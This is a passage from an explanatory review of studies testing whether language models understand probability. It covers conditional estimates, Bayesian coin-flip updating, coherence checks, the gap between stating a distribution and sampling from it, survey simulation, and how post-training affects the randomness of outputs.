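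Some questions concern conditional probabilities, such as the distribution of Z when X is A. In one example, X is A in 30 of the 60 observations, and among these Z is E 15 times, F 9 times and G 6 times, so the answer is 50%, 30% and 20%. To reach it, the model has to ignore half of the table, add up the rest and divide by 30 instead of 60.

The next table gives results for the largest distributions, which had 54 combinations. The arrows show the change when the researchers added one solved example to the prompt.

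| | Found the most frequent combination | Total variation distance of conditional estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 88% | 0.198 → 0.082 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% → 98% | 0.177 → 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 86% → 90% | 0.100 → 0.090 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% → 100% | 0.084 → 0.003 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% → 100% | 0.084 → 0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% → 100% | 0.016 → 0.0003 |

Finding the largest number in a list doesn't require understanding probability, so the conditional estimates are more informative. The solved example almost eliminated the errors of the last three models. One example can hardly teach a model what a conditional probability is, so these models probably already had the concept and needed a reminder of the steps. They may also have just copied the steps.

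Changing the names of the outcomes should make no difference, since the probabilities stay the same. Pournemat and colleagues replaced the letters with fruits, car brands, universities and other names, and asked models for the most frequent combination. Accuracy hardly changed for GPT-4.1 mini, changed somewhat more for Llama 3.3 70B, and fell sharply for Qwen 2.5 7B with some sets of names. A model whose accuracy falls like this may be influenced partly by what the names mean outside the problem.

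Even the best models struggled with long contexts. When GPT-4.1 mini saw the raw observations instead of the counts, it found the most frequent combination 87% of the time with 60 observations of 12 combinations, but only 28% of the time with 270 observations of 54. When it could write and run code, its accuracy on the larger set rose to 97%. Counting is therefore a good example of a performance factor, because the failure almost disappeared once the model no longer had to count without code.

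When sampling from the whole table, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini also produced samples that were closer on average to the target distribution than those from Python's random number generator. This suggests that the models were matching the expected count of each outcome instead of drawing at random, which they could do because the prompts asked for many samples in one reply (84, for example).

Further checks support this. The Durbin–Watson statistic is close to 2 when successive values are unrelated and close to 0 when each value resembles the one before. The six models scored between 0.002 and 0.64. The DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it would repeat each combination according to its count, and that it should shuffle the list but couldn't. When GPT-4.1 mini gave one sample per prompt, it strongly favoured common outcomes and seldom produced rare ones.

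The good results therefore show that a model can calculate with probabilities, by dividing 84 places among a dozen outcomes in the right proportions, but not that it can reproduce a distribution across independent calls. All six models did much worse when they had to sample from a conditional distribution, because they first had to work out the proportions.

### Learning a coin's bias from its flips

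Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After k heads in n flips, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. After seven heads in ten flips, that chance is 8/12, or about 67%.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, with this standard. They read the models' token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" after prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", without sampling any answers.

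Every model favoured heads when shown no previous flips. Stating the bias in the prompt, as in "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time", made little difference to the base models, which mostly still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever X was. Post-trained versions did somewhat better, especially when X was 0 or 100. By Lewis's standard, this counts against the base models, because their token probabilities are predictions and should be near 20% for heads when the prompt states a 20% chance.

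The models learned more from examples. Three flips in the prompt improved their estimates considerably, though even 100 did not remove the error. Gupta and colleagues then used a series in which heads had a 75% chance for the first 50 flips and a 25% chance for the last 50. The models' estimates followed the change, and recent flips affected them more than old ones. The researchers described this with a discount factor, γ. Each flip multiplies the running totals for heads and tails by γ, then adds 1 to the total for the side that came up. If γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 for the post-trained Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the post-trained Mistral 7B.

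Gupta and colleagues' description of the discount as slight fits Mistral, whose estimates rest on roughly the last eleven flips, but not a model with γ = 0.31. At that value, the latest flip has 69% of the weight, so a single flip can change which side the estimate favors. Some discounting is sensible for a coin whose bias might change, as this one's did, but a model that discounts this heavily learns little from earlier flips.

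A simple program could match the better models by counting heads among the recent flips. Base models learn to continue patterns, such as a list of flips, so good updating shows that a model tracks frequencies. The same models neglected a plainly stated percentage, which suggests that this tracking had little connection with the meaning of "percent".

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are also well behind current ones. The estimates again moved in the right direction across 100 flips, but smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

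The overshoot is hard to interpret because the researchers asked the models to "Predict the next flip" but took the token probability of heads as the models' estimate of the bias. The best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads, so a model that had worked out the bias exactly could still put nearly all the probability on heads, as Konold's students might have done. Asking for the chance as a percentage would have separated the estimate from the choice of answer.

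They also ran a more revealing task, in which the models saw 50 film ratings (with the titles hidden), judged which of four types of viewer had given them, and predicted that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. The models were bound to fall somewhat short of the ideal reasoner, because they knew only each type's average ratings while it had the full distributions. Still, they were better at working out a probability than at drawing conclusions from it, and drawing those conclusions is a large part of understanding a probability.

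### Judgements that have to agree

Someone who gives rain a 70% chance should give dry weather a 30% chance. Probability theory imposes many such constraints, and a tester can check them without knowing the true probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked models about the probabilities of related events in separate questions and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). The models' sums deviated from zero in much the same ways as people's do.

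That resemblance may not mean much, since a subject who gives the same answer to everything, such as 50%, deviates in a similar way. Such a subject would also pass the rain test, because its two answers of 50% add up to 100%.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, carried out a harder test on seven models from 2026. It uses the law of total probability:

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X given z)

In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives the sources' track records and how often careful and careless sources are right. These imply a 25.8% chance that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so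 the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

All seven models passed the simple checks. The probabilities they gave for a set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. On the harder test, Potash used log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), to measure the gap between the direct answer and the sum. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For some items, he also asked each question in three wordings to see how much of the gap persisted across them. The measure of the persistent gap gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap.

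| | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The average gap for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 2 percentage points. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. The estimates of how much persisted are imprecise because they come from only 57 items. Longer reasoning did not make a model more coherent, even when Potash compared different wordings of the same question.

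When an item stated every number and required only a short calculation, all the models were nearly coherent. They had more trouble when the prompt used phrases like "usually" and "most sources are careful", and when a claim was true only if several connected parts were true. On items with both difficulties, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini, but 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Coherence alone is still weak evidence. On the textile item, a model that answered 50% to every question would have no gap. Potash therefore also compared the answers with the true probabilities, and found that in every model the less coherent answers tended to be less accurate. This is partly arithmetic, because when two answers that should agree are far apart, at least one must be wrong.

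One mistake looks more like a conceptual confusion. A table showed how many batteries from two production lines had kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. Technicians had mostly used slow charging on one of the lines, so the success rate among slowly charged batteries partly reflected where they came from. The question was how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly regardless of its line. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the rate among batteries that had been charged slowly. The right answer was 60.5%, which follows from the separate figures for each line. DeepSeek gave those figures correctly in its other calls. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging, but each model made it only once, so it may have been a slip.

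Researchers also use classic fallacies to test coherence. In the best-known example, the conjunction fallacy, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Many judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first description can't be more probable than the second. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 was about as prone as people to this fallacy and to base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is.

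A correct answer to the Linda problem is now weak evidence that a model understands probability, because the problem and its solution appear throughout the training text. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) still includes it among its questions for models. Potash's claims with several parts are a better test because the names in them are invented. Haiku's direct estimates for these claims tended to be higher than those implied by its estimates for the parts, as the conjunction fallacy would predict, while Gemini's tended to be lower. So some models of late 2026 may still commit the fallacy, but not all of them do.

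### Defining a concept and using it

The tests so far rarely require definitions, although a good definition is what usually persuades people that a model understands something. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a good definition shouldn't be enough to persuade them. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that the words did not rhyme.

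Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding of a concept with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all haikus wrong in the same way. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if only people who understand the concept can answer all of them correctly. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model's correct answers to a keystone for people don't show that it understands the concept.

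They tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they defined correctly, their "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The classification rate is twice the error rate, so that pure guessing scores 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

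The researchers also prompted models to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate query, to classify that output as one or the other. The two answers conflicted about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2% of the time for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It adds that Mancoridis and colleagues had no basis for claiming that no human would fail in this way, because they did not test any people. The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, and halves all the published rates to compensate. Halving all of them goes too far, because Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling the rate only for classification, not for producing or editing examples. Another objection is to the examples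 of psychological bias, which came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

The most serious of these problems is the lack of a human comparison, which undermines the claim that the errors are peculiar to models. It does not undermine the finding that these models' definitions of concepts were a poor guide to whether they could use them. Models that classified several examples correctly, as well as defining the concept, were only modestly more likely to answer further questions correctly.

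The definition of a Potemkin concerns single answers that are right or wrong. A model that explains "70% of the time" and then always says "yes" doesn't clearly fit it, because no single "yes" is wrong. A clearer case would be a model that defines independence correctly and then says that tails is due after five heads. The study doesn't show how common such cases are, because none of its three subject areas was probability.

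### Results that are hard to explain without understanding

Some combinations of results rule out simple explanations. By Lewis's principle, a model that knows a coin has a 70% chance of heads should stick to 70% even after ten tails in a row. If it knows nothing about the coin, Bayes' rule puts the chance of heads after the same ten tails at 1/12, or about 8%. A program that counts recent flips would give the same answer in both cases, and so would one that ignores them. To get both right, a model has to distinguish evidence about an unknown chance from outcomes of a chance it already knows.

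Potash's results provide a combination of this kind for models of late 2026. On the verbal items, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave answers that were fairly coherent across separate calls and reasonably close to the truth. The simplest explanation is that these models have a general ability to turn evidence into expectations. They can't have remembered the answers, because the names and numbers were new. They did more than apply a formula to given figures, because they first had to decide what "usually" amounts to, and do so consistently. Giving a constant answer could make a model coherent, but it would not explain why these models' answers were also reasonably close to the truth.

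These models decided for themselves what the possible hypotheses were and turned the story into numbers. A statistical program can combine probabilities correctly without understanding anything, but it relies on a person for both of those steps. The evidence for any one model is still incomplete. The proofs come from models of late 2025, the tables and coin flips come from older ones, and Potash did not test whether GPT-6.1 Sol would set sensible odds or plan well under uncertainty. If a model did all of this and still answered "yes" on every call when told to say it 70% of the time, those answers would be a poor reason to conclude that it didn't know what 70% means.

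## Do models that state a distribution correctly also draw from it correctly?

Researchers have to give the same model both tests to show that it can describe a distribution but not draw from it. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They wrote five short prompts, each meant to imply a well-known distribution. In one, a place had averaged three births an hour, and the model had to give 100 estimates of the number of births in an hour. The textbook choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events happen in a fixed period. Another prompt asked for 100 answers, each with a 30% probability of being "0" and a 70% probability of being "1".

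When the researchers asked which distribution the numbers should follow, most models named the right one more than 80% of the time, though Vicuna and Llama 2 did worse on some prompts. The numbers the models generated were much less accurate. The researchers tested whether each set of 100 could plausibly have come from the target distribution, and none of the models' sets of births passed. On the 30/70 prompt, between 10% and 50% of the sets passed, depending on the model. Llama 2 had the highest rate, though it was one of the two models that were worse at naming distributions.

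The researchers concluded that models understand probability distributions but are poor at sampling from them. Their evidence for understanding is weak, because a student can learn to write "Poisson" whenever a question mentions an average per hour without knowing what the word means. Their evidence on sampling has problems too. One prompt gave a pupil's average test score but not the spread, so it didn't specify which normal distribution to match. The models also wrote all 100 numbers in one reply, so each number could depend on the earlier ones.

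### One answer at a time

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang asked for only one answer per call. Their prompt gave the probabilities of answering "1" and "0", and they sent it in 100 independent calls for each target probability. When the target for "1" was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only 2% of the time. Its share of "1" answers stayed near zero for targets below 50% and jumped to nearly 100% for targets above it. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest value Google allows, made almost no difference. The share also jumped at 50% in seven other models.

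When two words each had a 50% chance, Gemini often strongly favored one. Averaged over both word orders, it chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time. When Yang and Zhang lowered the chance of the word listed first to 49%, Gemini never chose that word in any of the eleven pairs they tested. Gemini was therefore using the percentages, since a one-point change overrode even its strongest preference, but it used them only to identify the likelier word.

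The description "always picks the most likely answer" fits these models well when they choose between two options, but not when they choose among three. In one three-option setting, the targets were 50% for "0", 40% for "1" and 10% for "2", so a model that always picked the most likely answer would have said "0" every time. One of the five models did, another never said "0", and the other three fell in between.

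### When the prompt does not state the proportion

A model can describe a 45% target by copying the number from the prompt. Yang and Zhang also gave five models a problem that required the models to work out the number. Biologists estimate how active a gene is by counting short fragments of genetic sequence, called reads, that match it. The prompt describes a read that matches two similar genes, A and B, equally well. Another 1,000 reads match only A, and 1,500 match only B. The model has to assign the ambiguous read to one gene so that the final counts reflect the genes' true activity as closely as possible.

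Since 1,000 of the 2,500 clear reads belong to A, the intended policy is to choose A 40% of the time. All five models worked this out but chose A almost 0% of the time. When Yang and Zhang changed the counts so that A's proportion was above 50%, the models chose A nearly always.

For a single read, B is the better answer because it leaves A with 1,000 of 2,501 reads, which is slightly closer to 40% than 1,001 of 2,501. Choosing at random works better when there are many doubtful reads and a separate call handles each one. With 500 of them, sending them all to B would reduce A's share to a third, while a 40/60 split would keep it at 40%. The prompt calls the read an "independent task" and mentions no others, so a model could reasonably have argued for B. But these models had concluded that they should choose A 40% of the time, and their answers did not follow that conclusion.

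### Playing against an opponent

Random choice has a clearer purpose when an opponent can exploit a pattern. In Yang and Zhang's version of matching pennies, the model wins $1.50 if both players choose heads and $1.00 if both choose tails. If they differ, the model loses $1.50 when it chose heads and $1.00 when it chose tails. Suppose that it chooses heads with probability p. Its average winnings are then:

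- If the opponent chooses heads: 1.5p − 1(1 − p) = 2.5p − 1
- If the opponent chooses tails: −1.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 2.5p

If p is above 0.4, the second figure is negative, so an opponent who knows p will choose tails. If p is below 0.4, the first is negative and the opponent will choose heads. Both figures are zero only when 5p = 2, or p = 0.4, and the opponent then gains nothing by knowing p.

Yang and Zhang report that the models could work out the correct mixture but did not play it. They varied the payoffs to change the correct value of p. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again jumped from one answer to the other at a threshold. The choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were less regular, and neither jumped at a threshold nor matched the correct proportions.

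The prompt describes a one-time game in which the opponent's safe strategy is to choose heads half the time. Against that strategy, heads and tails both earn the model zero on average, so always choosing tails loses money on average only if the opponent can predict it. In repeated rounds, an opponent who noticed the pattern would win a dollar each round.

A second game had a similar structure but a business setting. A start-up and a larger rival each choose between a luxury and an affordable product. The start-up earns nothing if both choose the same product, $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, and $15 million if it alone chooses affordable. If the rival only wants to keep the start-up's earnings down, the start-up should choose luxury 60% of the time, which guarantees it an average of $6 million whatever the rival does.

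The models were far less likely to look for a mixture here. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that the rival would block the $15 million option, so it chose luxury. It did not consider that the rival might predict this choice too. The model failed before it had a distribution to draw from, but someone who saw only the final answers could easily mistake this for the failure in matching pennies.

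Xiangming Gu and colleagues, who also measured token probabilities for random digits, tested newer Gemini models as security guards. On each call, the model chooses one of four servers to inspect. An attacker who has watched its past choices then attacks the server it inspects least often. The attack succeeds unless the model inspects that server, so the attacker's success rate is 1 minus the smallest inspection rate. If the model inspects each server a quarter of the time, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, which is the lowest success rate any inspection policy can achieve.

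Over 1,024 independent calls, the attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls and server B in nearly 30%, which left A and D almost unguarded. Although it varied its choices, it did hardly better against this attacker than a guard who always inspects the same server.

The result shows that poor draws can cause practical problems. It is weak evidence about whether a model knows the correct distribution, because the prompt specifies that each server should have an equal chance of selection.

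### Judging a coin and imitating one

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, had Llama 3.1 70B both judge coins and imitate them. They defined eleven coins, whose chances of producing a "1" ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. A Python program drew 100 outcomes from each coin. The researchers then paired every data set with every coin and asked the model whether that coin had produced that data.

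This makes an 11-by-11 grid of 121 questions. The right answer is "yes" on the diagonal, where each data set is paired with the coin it came from, and "no" everywhere else. The researchers repeated the questions five times. They then had the model generate 100 outcomes for each coin and judge its own data in the same way.

With the Python data, the model was good at rejecting the wrong coins and made only minor errors on the right ones. With its own data, it often failed to recognise the coin it had been imitating, except when the chance of "1" was 0% or 100%. It tended to attribute its data to a coin with a higher chance, because it had produced too many ones. Xiao and colleagues called the difference a knowledge–sampling gap.

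The diagonal matters more than the overall score because a model that answered "no" to every question would get 110 of the 121 right, or 91%, but score zero on the diagonal with either kind of data. Since Llama recognised most of the coins used to generate the Python data, its trouble with its own data must come mainly from its draws rather than its judgement.

To recognize whether a series of draws fits a stated probability, the model has to estimate the share of ones, compare it with that probability and allow for random variation, since 48 ones in 100 draws is consistent with a fair coin. But the test covers only part of what randomness means. A series that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has the right share of ones for a fair coin, so a model that only counted ones would accept it.

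The size of the gap also depended on the prompt's wording. The original prompt gave only the chance of "1". Across 101 targets from 0% to 100%, Llama's average total variation distance was about 0.25, the same as for a model that always gives the likelier answer. When the prompt gave both chances, with the chance of "1" first, the distance fell to about 0.12. Llama could presumably already infer that a 70% chance of "1" leaves 30% for "0", so the second wording probably improved its draws without adding information about the coin.

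### Opinion surveys

When a model simulates survey respondents, the prompt usually contains no percentages, so the model has to know how opinions vary within a group and then vary its answers to match. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested these two abilities separately. Five models estimated how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country would answer questions about politics, values and books. Each model gave its estimate once as a list of percentages and once as a string of 30 simulated answers (ABBBA...).

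Their *knowledge-to-simulation gap* is the percentage by which the error grows when the model simulates:

gap = (distance of the 30 answers from the real survey ÷ distance of the stated percentages) − 1

The distances are total variation distances, averaged over questions and groups. The last column, added here for comparison, is a rough estimate of the distance each model would reach if it drew 30 answers perfectly from its own stated percentages.

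| | Stated percentages | 30 simulated answers | Gap | Perfect draws from stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 35% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% | 0.25 |

Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 perfect draws from the real survey results would miss them by 0.115 on average, because the sample is so small. If this sampling error is independent of the error in the stated percentages, the two combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. By this estimate, the small sample size explains nearly all of the gap for GPT-3.5 and about half of it for GPT-4, but much less of it for Llama and Opus. A model could have avoided most of the sampling error by keeping count instead of drawing at random.

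The gap was wider for token probabilities, which determine how often each answer appears across independent calls. GPT-4's token probabilities were 0.550 away from the survey results, while its stated percentages were 0.229 away. Giving every answer the same probability would have been 0.363 away. Someone who used GPT-4 to simulate one respondent per call would therefore have matched the survey better by choosing answers uniformly at random, even though GPT-4 could describe the group fairly well.

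*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and simulated distributions in newer models, using nine tasks from economic games and a personality questionnaire. It measured error with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The next table covers first moves in the games, on a scale from 0 to 100, and questionnaire answers based on a person's age, sex and race, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lower distances are better.

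| | Games, simulated | Games, stated | Questionnaire, simulated | Questionnaire, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The three general-purpose models described the players' moves three to four times as accurately as they simulated them, partly because their simulated people were too alike. Across the nine tasks, the standard deviation of the leading general-purpose models' answers was only 53% to 70% as large as that of people's answers.

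The pattern was reversed in Centaur, a language model further trained on data from psychology experiments. Its simulated distributions were more accurate than its stated ones on all nine tasks. Huang and colleagues observe that models trained on human behaviour tend to show this reversal. But the other three such models in the comparison showed it on only three, five and five of the tasks, so Centaur may be a special case.

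General-purpose models also sometimes simulated a distribution more accurately than they stated it. Eleven of the thirteen did so when the task was to guess people's ages. But the two methods gave the models different information. In the simulation, the model saw each person's personality scores and guessed that person's age, whereas the stated distribution came from a single question about the whole population. The first moves in the games are a fairer comparison because the simulated players knew only the rules.

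All these comparisons assume that the stated percentages reflect what the model knows. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) adopts this assumption when it calls the stated percentages a model's "knowledge distribution" and the token probabilities its "behavior distribution". The paper compares the two in Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B on World Values Survey questions. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability.

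The stated percentages were closer to the survey results overall than the token probabilities were, but they were not clearly better at identifying the most popular answer. They were closer because people's answers were widely spread. The stated percentages were spread only slightly too widely, while the token probabilities were far too concentrated on one or two answers. A model that usually spreads its percentages widely can therefore score well even if it has little information about the group.

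Liu and colleagues asked OLMo for percentages without naming any country and compared them with people's answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although OLMo's training text contains almost no Mongolian. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly, so OLMo's flat percentages matched them well.

The researchers also checked the scores against two quizzes about everyday culture in 11 of these countries and regions. If a model matches a country because it knows about that country, it should also do better on that country's quiz. In nine of twelve comparisons, the scores based on token probabilities tracked the quiz results more closely than those based on stated percentages. Eleven places are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to treat stated percentages as knowledge and token probabilities as only behaviour.

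### Two conclusions from one failure

Researchers broadly agree that models often state a distribution better than they draw from it, but they disagree about what this means. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) treat the failure to draw correctly as a lack of understanding. Ten of the eleven models they tested failed on all 15 distributions when each draw came from an independent call. The models did somewhat better when they produced draws in batches, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the earlier draws being visible, not to "an internalized understanding of probability distributions". They add that a model that needs an outside program to sample from even basic distributions may have learned only to talk about randomness.

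This conclusion assumes that anyone who understands a distribution can draw from it. Zhao and colleagues did not test the models' knowledge separately, so their results cannot support that assumption. Other results count against it. Gemini 3 Pro, one of their eleven models, wrote proofs in the experiment by Cao and colleagues that are hard to reconcile with the idea that it can only talk about randomness. If both Gemini 3 Pro and much weaker models fail nearly all of the sampling test, the test does not distinguish models that understand probability from models that don't.

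Zhao and colleagues compare sampling without a program to doing mathematics without a calculator. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a pupil can multiply two numbers by following a method, but no method produces a random number without a source of chance. The decoder supplies the chance, but the model must set its token probabilities correctly to use it, which is a task that a pupil doing arithmetic doesn't face.

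A narrower version of their claim is reasonable. A model that always places the correct answer to a quiz question at C can't do a job many people need done, however well it explains uniform distributions. If "understanding" means being able to do that job, these models lack it. But that definition is a choice, and it leaves open whether they understand probability in the ordinary sense.

Xiangming Gu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that models know the right distribution but cannot act on it, a problem they describe with the established term "knowing–doing gap". Their evidence is that models described the target distribution well in their written reasoning before drawing from it badly, and that the stronger models could convert random numbers supplied in the prompt into correctly distributed answers.

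The written descriptions are weak evidence, because the prompts had already named the distributions. The conversions are better, since a model that could only repeat the percentages could not do them. To turn a number between 0 and 1 into one of four directions with chances of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%, a model has to divide the range into pieces of the right lengths.

A model might know that A should come up 40% of the time and be able to draw from that distribution, yet wrongly believe that any single reply should give the more likely answer, much as some of Konold's students interpreted a 70% chance of rain as a forecast of rain. That mistake would count against the model's conceptual understanding, not its execution.

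The jump at 50% would appear if a model held this mistaken belief, but also if it tried to randomise and its token probabilities were far too extreme. The server task is ambiguous too. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have tried to choose evenly and failed, or it may have treated any server as acceptable and defaulted to C.

The batch results favour an intermediate view. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, the first answer still switched abruptly as the target crossed 50%, but the second tended to compensate. With a target just below 50%, for example, models usually answered "0" and then "1". They evidently understood that the target applied to the answers as a group. But this behaviour is also consistent with treating the target as a quota to fill, which is no help in choosing a single answer.

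### How much a correct statement shows

A model's correct statement of a target distribution is stronger evidence of understanding when the prompt supplies less of that distribution. When GPT-4o described a 70/30 target in the test by Jang and colleagues, the prompt had already given it the numbers. Its description showed that it could read and restate them, which a fairly simple program could also do. The same is true when a Gemini model explains that it should inspect the four servers equally often.

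Naming the Poisson distribution takes some recognition, since the prompt doesn't include the word, but the phrase "an average of 3 babies" may be enough to trigger the name. The opinion surveys have a different weakness. Their prompts don't contain the answer, but a good answer mostly reflects knowledge of people's opinions, and the Mongolian example shows that it may not reflect even that.

Llama's judgements of the Python data are more convincing, because the model had to connect a percentage with a new set of outcomes. The answers about the gene reads and matching pennies are also more convincing, because Yang and Zhang varied the counts and payoffs, so a model could not succeed by remembering one figure. To arrive at 40% for gene A, a model had to infer that the doubtful reads should be assigned in the same proportion as the clear ones. These models could therefore apply the idea of a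 proportion where nobody had stated one. It is less clear whether they also inferred that their single answer was supposed to be one random draw, because a model can work out the right policy for many reads without working out what that policy means for the one it is assigning.

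## Why does a model that knows the proportions fail to produce them?

A model's answers can miss a 70/30 target for several reasons, only some of which involve misunderstanding the instruction. If post-training or the decoder's settings distort the output, the model may still understand what it was asked to do. If it takes "say yes with probability 70%" to mean "give the more likely answer", it has misunderstood the instruction. Experiments that change one factor at a time can partly separate these causes.

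### Post-training

Xiangming Gu and colleagues asked two post-trained models, with reasoning switched off, for a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely, and read the token probabilities. Qwen3-8B gave one digit 66% and another 31%. OLMo3-7B-Think gave 69% to 3 and 15% to 7. The base versions of both models gave every digit between 5% and 14%. The total variation distance from an even split was 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and 0.65 for OLMo3-7B-Think, compared with about 0.12 and 0.11 for their base versions.

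A base model can look better than it is on an even target, because a model that ignored the instruction might also spread its probability fairly evenly over the digits. Jang and colleagues included uneven targets in their comparison. The table gives distances from the 70/30 target and average distances over five targets.

| | 70/30, base | 70/30, post-trained | Average, base | Average, post-trained |
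|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models' prompts included three worked examples, since a base model may not answer at all without them, while the post-trained models got only the question, in chat format. That format may itself cause some of the loss of output diversity, according to a 2025 finding that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites.

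In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues removed this difference by using the same prompt throughout. They calculated how much post-training had changed the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then added various fractions of that change to the base model. Qwen's average distance rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125% of it. So post-training does make the draws worse, although the prompt format probably accounts for some of the gap between 0.46 and the 0.54 in the table.

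Further training does not always have this effect. Qwen's coding model, which was trained on trillions more tokens but not instruction-tuned, scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model it started from. In the OLMo-2 series, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on comparisons between replies, and 0.44 after training with rewards for checkable answers.

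Rewards could do this through simple arithmetic. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, its expected reward is:

p × reward for "yes" + (1 − p) × reward for "no"

If the reward for "yes" is even slightly higher than the reward for "no", the expected reward is highest when p is 1. If the rewards are equal, every value of p gives the same expected reward, so the objective doesn't keep p at 0.7. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this is why models settle on a few answers even when developers tune the training carefully.

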